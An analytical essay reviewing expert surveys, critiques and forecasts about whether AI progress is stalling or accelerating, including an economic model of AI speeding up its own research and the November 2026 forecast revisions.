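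### Can present methods go all the way?

The surveys closest to the question of stagnation mostly cover whether existing methods will reach a limit. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

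In the same survey, 30% of respondents expected an "NLP winter" within ten years and 62% within thirty. No large survey has come closer to asking researchers to predict a stall, but this one defined a winter as a fall of at least half in funding and jobs from their peak. Funding can fall while the technology is still improving, for instance because investors had expected profits sooner, and a field can still attract a lot of money after progress has stopped.

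In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of these, 76% called it unlikely or very unlikely. People who believe that progress is stalling often cite this figure, and it does show that only a minority of academics are confident that scaling alone would be enough. But the question was about how far current approaches can go, not when progress might slow.

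Interviews show more clearly where researchers disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some worked at laboratories such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and others at universities including Berkeley and Princeton. They largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics in the near future, and eventually at developing AI. They disagreed about what would happen after AI went from assisting developers to developing AI autonomously. Academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff that explosive growth would follow.

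The dispute is about acceleration, and the academics' view is compatible with steady progress. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how widely either view is held, and people who believe in explosive growth may be more likely to take jobs at laboratories. Interviewees worried that AI-assisted progress would happen out of public view. If it does, academics will find it increasingly hard to judge the pace.

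Laboratory staff also expect more of AI than the general workforce does. In October 2026, Sacher and colleagues reported that over half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of what they now do in their jobs. Only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. Some of that gap must come from differences in the jobs, since much of the work at an AI company is programming, which is less common elsewhere.

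Portfolio notes that the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, expected much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies, and that the public expected even less than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, the experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

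According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert on the panel expected 28% of colleagues to end up choosing "slow" progress as the best description of 2030 and 23% to choose "rapid", which leaves about half for the moderate scenario. The "slow" scenario doesn't require progress to halt, since AI is still a useful assistant in it, though it falls short of transforming society. The panel's spring 2026 forecast of a seven-month doubling doesn't suggest a halt either.

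The most recent answers come from the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech reports that 19.4% said current methods are enough to reach AGI, 26.2% said they might be, and 52.4% saw a need for a fundamental breakthrough. That majority is only 54 people and could easily disappear in a repeat of the poll. The drop from the AAAI panel's 76% may not reflect a change in opinion, because the two polls asked different questions of different people. The AAAI survey, for instance, did not offer "might be enough" as an answer.

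Only four of the 103 respondents thought AGI was impossible. When asked about AI that speeds up its own research and development, with each version helping to build a better one, 26.2% said such systems already exist and another 21.4% expected them within two years. This suggests that few researchers now think machine learning can't advance any further, although no question in the poll was worded that way.

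### How the forecasts turned out

The 2016 respondents gave even odds that AI would translate languages by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by early 2023, about three years ahead of the forecast. The respondents also expected AI to reach 20 of their 32 milestones within ten years. If they were well calibrated, it should have reached more than half of those 20 by mid-2026.

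A single announcement can make a short-range forecast out of date. In a survey on AI in 2025, forecasters predicted the best score at the end of that year on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model from those who answered afterwards. Before 2024 was over, o3's reported score of 24% had exceeded the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. The later group predicted much higher scores.

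Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate the pace, and only mildly. What they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result favors his earlier position, though he rates his own forecasts as too slow as well.

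The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a less partisan source, lends some support. Its contributors agree that general-purpose AI has been improving faster than many experts anticipated, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will improve from here.

Forecasts that proved too low don't show that progress accelerated. If forecasters expected the doubling time of some measure to lengthen from seven months to ten, and it stayed at seven, their forecasts would be too low even though the pace hadn't changed. Such forecasts are evidence against a stall, unless the forecasters expected something even worse, but they are consistent with both steady progress and a speed-up. The measure being forecast may also be flawed. If benchmark scores overstate what AI can do, a forecaster whose benchmark prediction was too low may still have been right about the underlying ability.

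Predictions about obstacles are harder to check than predictions about dates. For *Deep limitations?* (2021), Cremer interviewed 25 experts, who named 40 limitations of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. She traced their disagreements to five open questions, including whether such networks can form abstractions, generalise to unfamiliar situations and learn to plan. Models have improved at all three since then. Whether they have overcome the obstacles depends on how much abstraction or planning each expert had in mind, so an expert who was pessimistic in 2020 could still see the limitation in today's systems.

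## The view that progress is stalling or soon will

Few researchers now claim that the best models have stopped improving. A more common claim is that the methods behind recent gains are nearing their limit. Some people who hold this view think current models lack something that more scale can't supply. Others expect data, computing power or money to run short, or think researchers are concentrating on too few ideas. Any of these arguments could be wrong without affecting the others.

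### A missing ingredient

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the best-known critic of relying on language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs. According to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026), LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from "world models", systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves.

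Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). LeCun grants that this works very well for coding and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but argues that most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict than text. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere without human help.

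He also compares how much data children and models learn from. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese news report, gives his figures. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes of visual data per second, for a total of about 115 terabytes.

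Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. What a child sees changes little from one second to the next, whereas text condenses what people thought worth writing down. Children born blind also learn to reason and to find their way around. If LeCun is right that the physical world holds so much useful data, that weakens the separate worry that developers are running out of data.

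In talks since 2023, LeCun has also given a mathematical argument. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)^n.

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. Long tasks therefore look out of reach for any system that works token by token.

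Both assumptions are doubtful, since reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back to fix it. But even if they hold, the formula doesn't imply a stall. The task length at which the success rate falls to 50% is about 0.69/e, so halving e doubles that length. If developers halve e every seven months, the length doubles every seven months, the pace that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites for software tasks. Progress would stall only if e stopped falling, which the formula doesn't predict.

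Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks further progress requires an ability that current models lack, which is to learn abstract rules and apply them to anything. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a small network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples. The examples were all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The network could copy even numbers it had never seen, but it turned 1111 into 1110. The part of the network that produced the last digit had never been trained to output a 1, and what the other parts had learned about their digits didn't transfer to it. A person would have seen that the rule was "repeat the input". Marcus argues that today's models have the same weakness on a larger scale, and so are unreliable in situations unlike their training examples.

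In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued that more scale wouldn't fix this and called for combining neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. Developers have since built something similar. A model that can write and run code can copy any binary number, because the program applies the rule. Marcus made this point himself in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). He may well be right that neural networks need such programs, but if developers can add them to existing models, their absence is a weak reason to expect progress to stall.

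LeCun's missing ingredient may be harder to add, but he has underestimated language models before. On a podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a distant successor to GPT-3 would never learn it. Within about a year and a half, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Text evidently contains more knowledge of the physical world than he had assumed, though clearing a table is much harder than answering a question about one. If he is right about robots, they could remain clumsy for years while language models keep getting better at code and mathematics.

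### Inputs that may run out

Every five years, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the 12 key points of the study's third report, published in November 2026. The first is that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that new high-quality data is getting scarce and that computing power for frontier models costs too much.

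That headline goes further than the panel, which says the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and inference compute and expects better algorithms and smaller models to drive the next phase. In its twelfth point, the panel calls the recent pace of development unprecedented and says that, if it continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), from the institute that hosts AI100, also describes capabilities as advancing quickly. The AI100 report is good evidence that experts think one route to progress is narrowing, but it doesn't predict a stall.

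Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, said in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays that he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. One of the essays, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), helps explain why. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. This stage originally used very little compute, so developers could enlarge it many times over at little cost. Ord argues that they can't repeat such a large increase at little cost.

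Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1 unit of compute and the rest of training uses 99. Multiplying the compute for reinforcement learning by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning also uses 99 units, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. From then on, developers can't expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total training compute.

Ord's arithmetic is sound, but developers might find something else that is cheap to expand, as they did with reinforcement learning. His argument also points to slowing rather than stalling, because growing budgets would still bring some improvement. Measurements from 2027 and 2028 can test his forecast because it gives a date.

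The size of the budget depends on investors. Constantin quotes the AI100 panel's verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way". Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, cites David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who thinks only AGI could justify the spending now planned. If he is right, even a modest slowdown could cause investors to lose confidence and companies to buy fewer chips, so the next models would improve even less. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, disagrees. He says the sums are large but not impossible, and that changes to advertising, search and software could make AI a big opportunity without AGI.

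Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and leads the *International AI Safety Report*, also worries that a stall could cause a financial crash, because many investors are counting on steady advances. Landymore quotes him as seeing "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody can quickly solve. But Bengio calls a stall "a minority scenario" and thinks continued progress is more likely.

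### Too few ideas

Lu and colleagues studied 7.2 million papers and found that attention in computer science has narrowed since 2017, which they think could delay the next breakthrough. They argue that researchers make breakthroughs by recombining existing ideas, so a field that gathers around one winning design may lose the variety of ideas it needs to replace that design. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before they came to dominate AI.

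To track the supply of ideas, the study counts a noun as a living idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead once it has failed to meet that standard for three years. After each breakthrough, the number of living ideas rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, then drops below it instead of levelling off. The drop was modest after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and severe after the Transformer. Since 2022, the count has begun to bend downwards before reaching its new ceiling.

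Researchers have also moved into AI, the destination of 54% of 918,862 recorded switches between subfields of computer science. Peer reviewers' confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, possibly because conferences struggle to match papers to experts. Unsure reviewers may be less willing to risk supporting an unfamiliar idea, though the study doesn't test this.

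A related study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), looked at other sciences and found that, among papers that use AI, the top 20% receive about 80% of the citations. James Evans is an author of both studies, so this one isn't independent support.

*Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that these findings don't show that Transformers have reached a technical limit or that models are improving more slowly. Investment, computing power and commercial demand all grew over the same period, so the study can't identify what caused the narrowing. It also leaves out unpublished work at companies, which is a serious gap because those companies build the frontier models.

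The recent downturn in living ideas may also be partly an artefact, because the data end in December 2025 and the newest words have had the least time to meet the two-year standard. Lu and colleagues say they can't predict the next breakthrough, so their findings don't show when progress might stall.

### Earlier claims of a stall

People have claimed many times that AI progress was stalling. In 1966 ALPAC, a US government committee, saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the foreseeable future. Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, argued in *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way* (2018) that much larger networks weren't proportionately better and that self-driving cars were falling short of what had been promised. In May 2020 Matthew Hutson reported in the journal *Science* that core progress had stalled in some areas of AI.

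Marcus published his "wall" essay in March 2022. In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading companies were seeing weaker gains from larger training runs. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Landymore recalls the launch as disappointing, with marginal benchmark gains and complaints from users that the model was worse to talk to.

| Date | Who | What had supposedly stopped | What happened in the next two years |
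|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | ALPAC | Progress towards useful machine translation | Little progress, and US government funding largely dried up |
| May 2018 | Piekniewski | Gains from larger networks; progress on self-driving cars | OpenAI's language models grew from 117 million to 175 billion adjustable connections and improved greatly; self-driving cars remained rare |
| May 2020 | Hutson | Real gains in some subfields | Unclear for those subfields; language models improved greatly |
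| March 2022 | Marcus | Gains in comprehension and truthfulness from scale | GPT-4 was much better at answering questions but still made up facts |
| November 2024 | The Information, Reuters, Bloomberg | Large gains from bigger training runs | OpenAI's bigger GPT-4.5 brought modest gains; reasoning models improved quickly; Google credited part of Gemini 3's improvement to better initial training |
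| August 2025 | Critics of GPT-5 | Large gains from one frontier model to the next | By late 2026, Epoch AI's index was still rising at about 14 points a year |

ALPAC was right, although its report helped make the prediction come true by discouraging funding. Several later claims were right about something specific but wrong about the field as a whole. Piekniewski was right to doubt that self-driving cars would arrive soon. The reports of November 2024 seem to have described OpenAI's difficulties accurately, but they appeared just as reasoning models were providing another way to improve performance.

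GPT-5 shows how frequent releases can create the impression of a stall. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users compared GPT-5 with a recent predecessor. If capability rises by 14 points a year and a company releases one model a year, each model scores 14 points higher than the last. If it releases one every three months, each scores only 3.5 points higher, so each release looks less impressive even though the models are improving just as fast.

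The table probably makes sceptics look worse than they are, because people are more likely to remember a bold claim that failed than a correct prediction that some minor technique would yield few further gains.

### Gains that vanished under equal tuning

Hutson's article drew on studies that re-tested published methods under equal conditions. Before training a network, researchers choose settings, such as how strongly each example adjusts the connections. They can tune these settings by trying many and keeping the best. A researcher who tunes a new method but runs an older one with default settings can make the new one look better even if the two are equally good.

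Suppose two methods are equally good and that, for both, scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 50 random settings will score about 2.2 points above the average. If researchers try 50 settings for the new method and one for the old, they should expect to report a gain of about 2.2 points. The gains from five such papers would add up to about 11 points, even though none of the new methods was better than the old one.

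In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found this kind of problem in metric learning, which trains a network to represent images as points so that similar images end up close together. A simple method from 2006 pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs at least a set distance apart. Later papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of such decade-old methods. Some of these papers had used a better underlying network for the new method than for the old one. Many had also chosen their settings using scores on the test images, which inflates the results.

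The researchers then reran the comparison, giving every method the same underlying network and the same automated search for good settings, and using the test images only at the end. The old methods performed about as well as the new ones. The paper calls the real improvement over the years "marginal at best".

The evidence on network pruning, which removes connections from a network to make it smaller, is less clear-cut. *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers but couldn't determine how much progress there had been, because the papers used so many different datasets and network designs and so often left out comparisons with earlier methods. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) tested pruning methods more directly. It found that, with careful tuning, deleting the weakest connections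 worked about as well as two more complicated methods, or better.

These studies show that a subfield can publish apparent improvements for years while making little real progress. They are a good reason to distrust any claim that a new method is better when its inventors ran the comparison. But they didn't predict what would happen at the frontier, because they held the network and data fixed to isolate the effect of the new method, while frontier developers were making both much larger.

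OpenAI released CLIP, an image-and-text model, in January 2021. Much like the 2006 method, its training pulled matching pairs together and pushed other pairs apart, but the pairs were 400 million images and their captions. CLIP could sort images into categories it had never specifically trained on. The far larger dataset made much more difference than the small changes to the training method that researchers had spent years on.

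This is reassuring about past progress but less so about the future, because if much of the gain came from scale and little from better methods, a shortage of data or computing power would slow progress more.

### How much the failed predictions count

A forecaster who keeps predicting a stall too early deserves less trust the next time, but that record doesn't refute an argument that others can check for themselves. Piekniewski's 2018 mistake about larger networks, for example, doesn't weaken Ord's arithmetic on reinforcement learning.

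The failures count more against some arguments than others. Marcus claimed that neural networks had a weakness that scale wouldn't fix, so each improvement in reasoning from scale is evidence against that claim. The argument about data is different because a shortage may have little effect until it is close. If the supply of useful text is fixed and developers triple the amount they use every year, then two years before they run out they are using only a ninth of it, and progress may show no sign of slowing.

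The best reply to the sceptics is that developers have found new ways to improve models before when an existing method stopped working as well. When larger training runs began to yield smaller gains than expected in 2024, developers kept capability rising with reasoning models. This makes another replacement more likely, but there have been too few such cases to count on developers finding one in time to prevent a stall.

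Experts who weren't arguing for a stall have also underestimated scaling. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes a talk by Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the latest AI100 panel, on the predictions the previous panel made in 2021. He asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling up the Transformer would go.

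## The view that AI is speeding up its own development

Some researchers think AI systems already do enough AI research to speed up progress, and that better systems will speed it up further. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Researchers can now roughly estimate the effect, because in 2026 AI companies began publishing figures on how much their own models help them.

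### The chain of reasoning

The argument starts with labour, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how work at the company changed. Until 2023, people wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other tech company. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 AI agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files.

A laboratory can add labour by running more copies of an agent, without hiring anyone. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, predicted that within a year or two each frontier laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Research output would then grow much faster than the human staff. The extra research would improve training methods and so produce a more capable model, which would do more of the research on its successor.

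The conclusion that AI is speeding up its own development follows only if AI's work raises a laboratory's research output and the added output makes models improve faster. AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code and barely raise its research output if something other than coding limits the research. Output could also rise a lot without models improving any faster if each improvement has become harder to find.

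People who say that this "recursive self-improvement" has begun don't all mean the same thing. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a note for METR, found that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI ability to AI improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself without human help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that it was starting to happen across the industry, a claim that is fairly uncontroversial under the loosest of these definitions but would be astonishing under the strictest.

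Nine economists therefore built a model that avoids the term. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if human staff and computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose that a 1% improvement in training methods produces better AI, which does more research, which improves the methods by a further 0.5%. That brings another 0.25%, then 0.125%, and so on. The total is

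1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2%.

Suppose each 1% gain brings a further b%. If b is below 1, the feedback dies out, and an initial 1% gain grows to 1/(1 − b)% in total. That total is 2% when b is 0.5 and 10% when b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, each round of gains is at least as large as the one before, and the process sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold from a standard economic model of research. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Let E be the percentage by which yearly improvements in A grow when A itself rises by 1%, with staff and compute held fixed. If E is above 1, the improvements grow faster than A does, so the growth rate rises. E has two parts:

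E = s + a.

Here s is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is below 1 if ideas get harder to find fast enough to slow growth when research effort stays fixed. The other part, a, is the effect through AI, because better methods make AI more capable and more capable AI makes more discoveries. These relate to the first example by b = a/(1 − s). If s is 0.2 and a is 0.4, then E is 0.6 and b is 0.5.

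As long as E stays constant, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the previous one. With E at 0.6, each doubling takes about a third longer. With E at 1.5, each takes only 71% as long, so if the first takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third takes 6. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which is impossible. *From AGI to ASI* notes that in finite systems this kind of growth normally meets resistance and levels off in an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows how far AI research is from that slowdown.

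In reality, staff and computing power are still growing, so even weak feedback speeds up progress. Under the same model, if those inputs grow steadily and b is 0.5, progress eventually becomes twice as fast as it would be without the feedback, then stays at that pace. When people hear that AI has doubled a laboratory's rate of progress, I think they often miss that the doubling could be most of a one-time increase rather than the start of a runaway process.

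### Where the loop stands

To estimate how strong the loop is, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that better methods raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in training compute would. On that assumption, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. They also estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1%.

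With those two figures, the loop sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15% (1/6.5). The actual increase is the least certain number in the calculation. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points that separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. That gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point.

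Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a b of about 0.56, so a 1% gain in methods eventually becomes a gain of about 2.3%. This feedback is substantial but not self-sustaining. According to the paper, the loop appears to be getting stronger and could become self-sustaining in the near future.

Whitfill and Cunningham call this calibration "very loose". The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects b.

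| Assumption | b |
|---|---|
| The paper's own figures | 0.56 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to staff, who make up a third of research inputs | 0.19 |
| The fourfold gain all came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |

None of these changes is far-fetched. The paper says that a gain in staff productivity overstates the gain in research, because research also needs computing power. It cites an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. It also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold yearly progress, which covers every stage of training, while the threefold figure covers only the first. The timing of the productivity gain is my own hypothetical, but early coding agents were much less useful than recent ones, so later points probably contributed more.

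Other corrections would lower b. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research effort may also have begun to grow much faster than threefold a year, since laboratories now devote far more computing power to coding agents. If methods haven't improved correspondingly faster, each unit of effort is yielding less. The published evidence isn't yet enough to determine which side of the threshold the loop is on.

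### Experiments need computing power

Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power as well as labour. If research output is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, a hundredfold increase in labour with the same chips raises output only tenfold. If labour and computing power can't replace each other at all, extra labour adds nothing once the chips are fully used. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how far one can replace the other.

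Those who expect acceleration reply that better methods let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. More capable AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. The paper includes this economic loop in a larger version of its model, but predicts that it will work more slowly than the research loop.

Training compute may also be a limit. There is evidence that improvements in methods have mostly helped models trained with a lot of compute. In an extreme version, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods, capability equals T × A until A reaches T, and T × T after that. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and raising A further adds nothing.

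But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to train ever larger ones. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more of it. We don't know how many such methods exist, so past data can't settle the question.

### Some research is hard to automate

AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose training requires two processes that each use one unit of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and further improvements to the same process would hardly help. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then slows because of the parts AI hasn't improved.

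Research taste, or judgement about which ideas are worth testing, is the obstacle named most often. According to the newsletter thezvi, human researchers are still needed mainly because their taste is better than AI's. AI's taste is improving too, but it is harder to measure than coding ability because a laboratory may not learn for months whether it chose a good direction.

A related possibility is that AI gets better at research much faster than at most other work. It can practise on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster or proving a theorem. Progress on these tasks could lead to more progress of the same kind, while AI's ability to run a business or treat patients improves at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also say a narrow system might discover a way for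 models to learn efficiently from experience, which would help with everything else.

Data could create the same split. If most improvements in methods are really improvements in training data, as one researcher they cite argues, AI will improve fastest in areas where it can generate and check that data itself.

### Ideas get harder to find

Like the chip industry, AI research may need ever more effort to keep up the same pace. Studies of AI software suggest that past discoveries alone wouldn't sustain an acceleration. The model already includes this objection as s, so the objection doesn't refute the argument. The outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than the remaining ideas become harder to find.

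AI agents may run into this problem sooner than people do. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare the agents' work to picking apples, because agents quickly collect the improvements within easy reach and then slow down. METR's investigators reported no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check it.

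Whitfill and Cunningham conclude that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Their conclusion is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but a lack of proven obstacles isn't evidence that acceleration will happen. Politics could also slow AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 US data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

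### Forecasts before November 2026

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. Later that year, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%.

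By spring, forecast dates were moving earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group considers this milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's dates barely changed in August.

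Others gave a wide range of dates. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simple model in METR's *Notes* that predicts AI will do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it described its progress in *Research acceleration*. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed recursive self-improvement in an essay at the same time. The 2028 date is a target, so it shows what OpenAI is trying to do more than how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

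### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The next day, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether b is above 1. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

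The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is also a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since staff are only one input to research.

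All the group's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. A company would rather rely on such AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median forecast had been around 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

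The group reached its date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Apply a simple model of the loop by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
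| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because much of the evidence comes from one company, and Davidson's model gives that date only if the software loop sustains itself, which is the point in dispute. The February date also moves later if the model must match the group's estimate for May 2026, a much smaller speed-up of 1.2 times.

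Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, spoke in a personal capacity that month. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he said that much faster gains were likely within a year or two as AI automates AI research. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, odds he finds alarming.

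These forecasts aren't independent. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single source, and Cotra discussed her post with Lifland and Kokotajlo before publishing it. Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence and that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in the pace of its own models. So the November revisions are best treated as several interpretations of one report, and they would all weaken if its estimate is too high.

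Some people thought the revisions pointed in the right direction but did not accept the new dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, gave a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and worried that others were treating a possibility as the default. On 27 November Kokotajlo debated the question with Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

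## The view that progress is fast but steady

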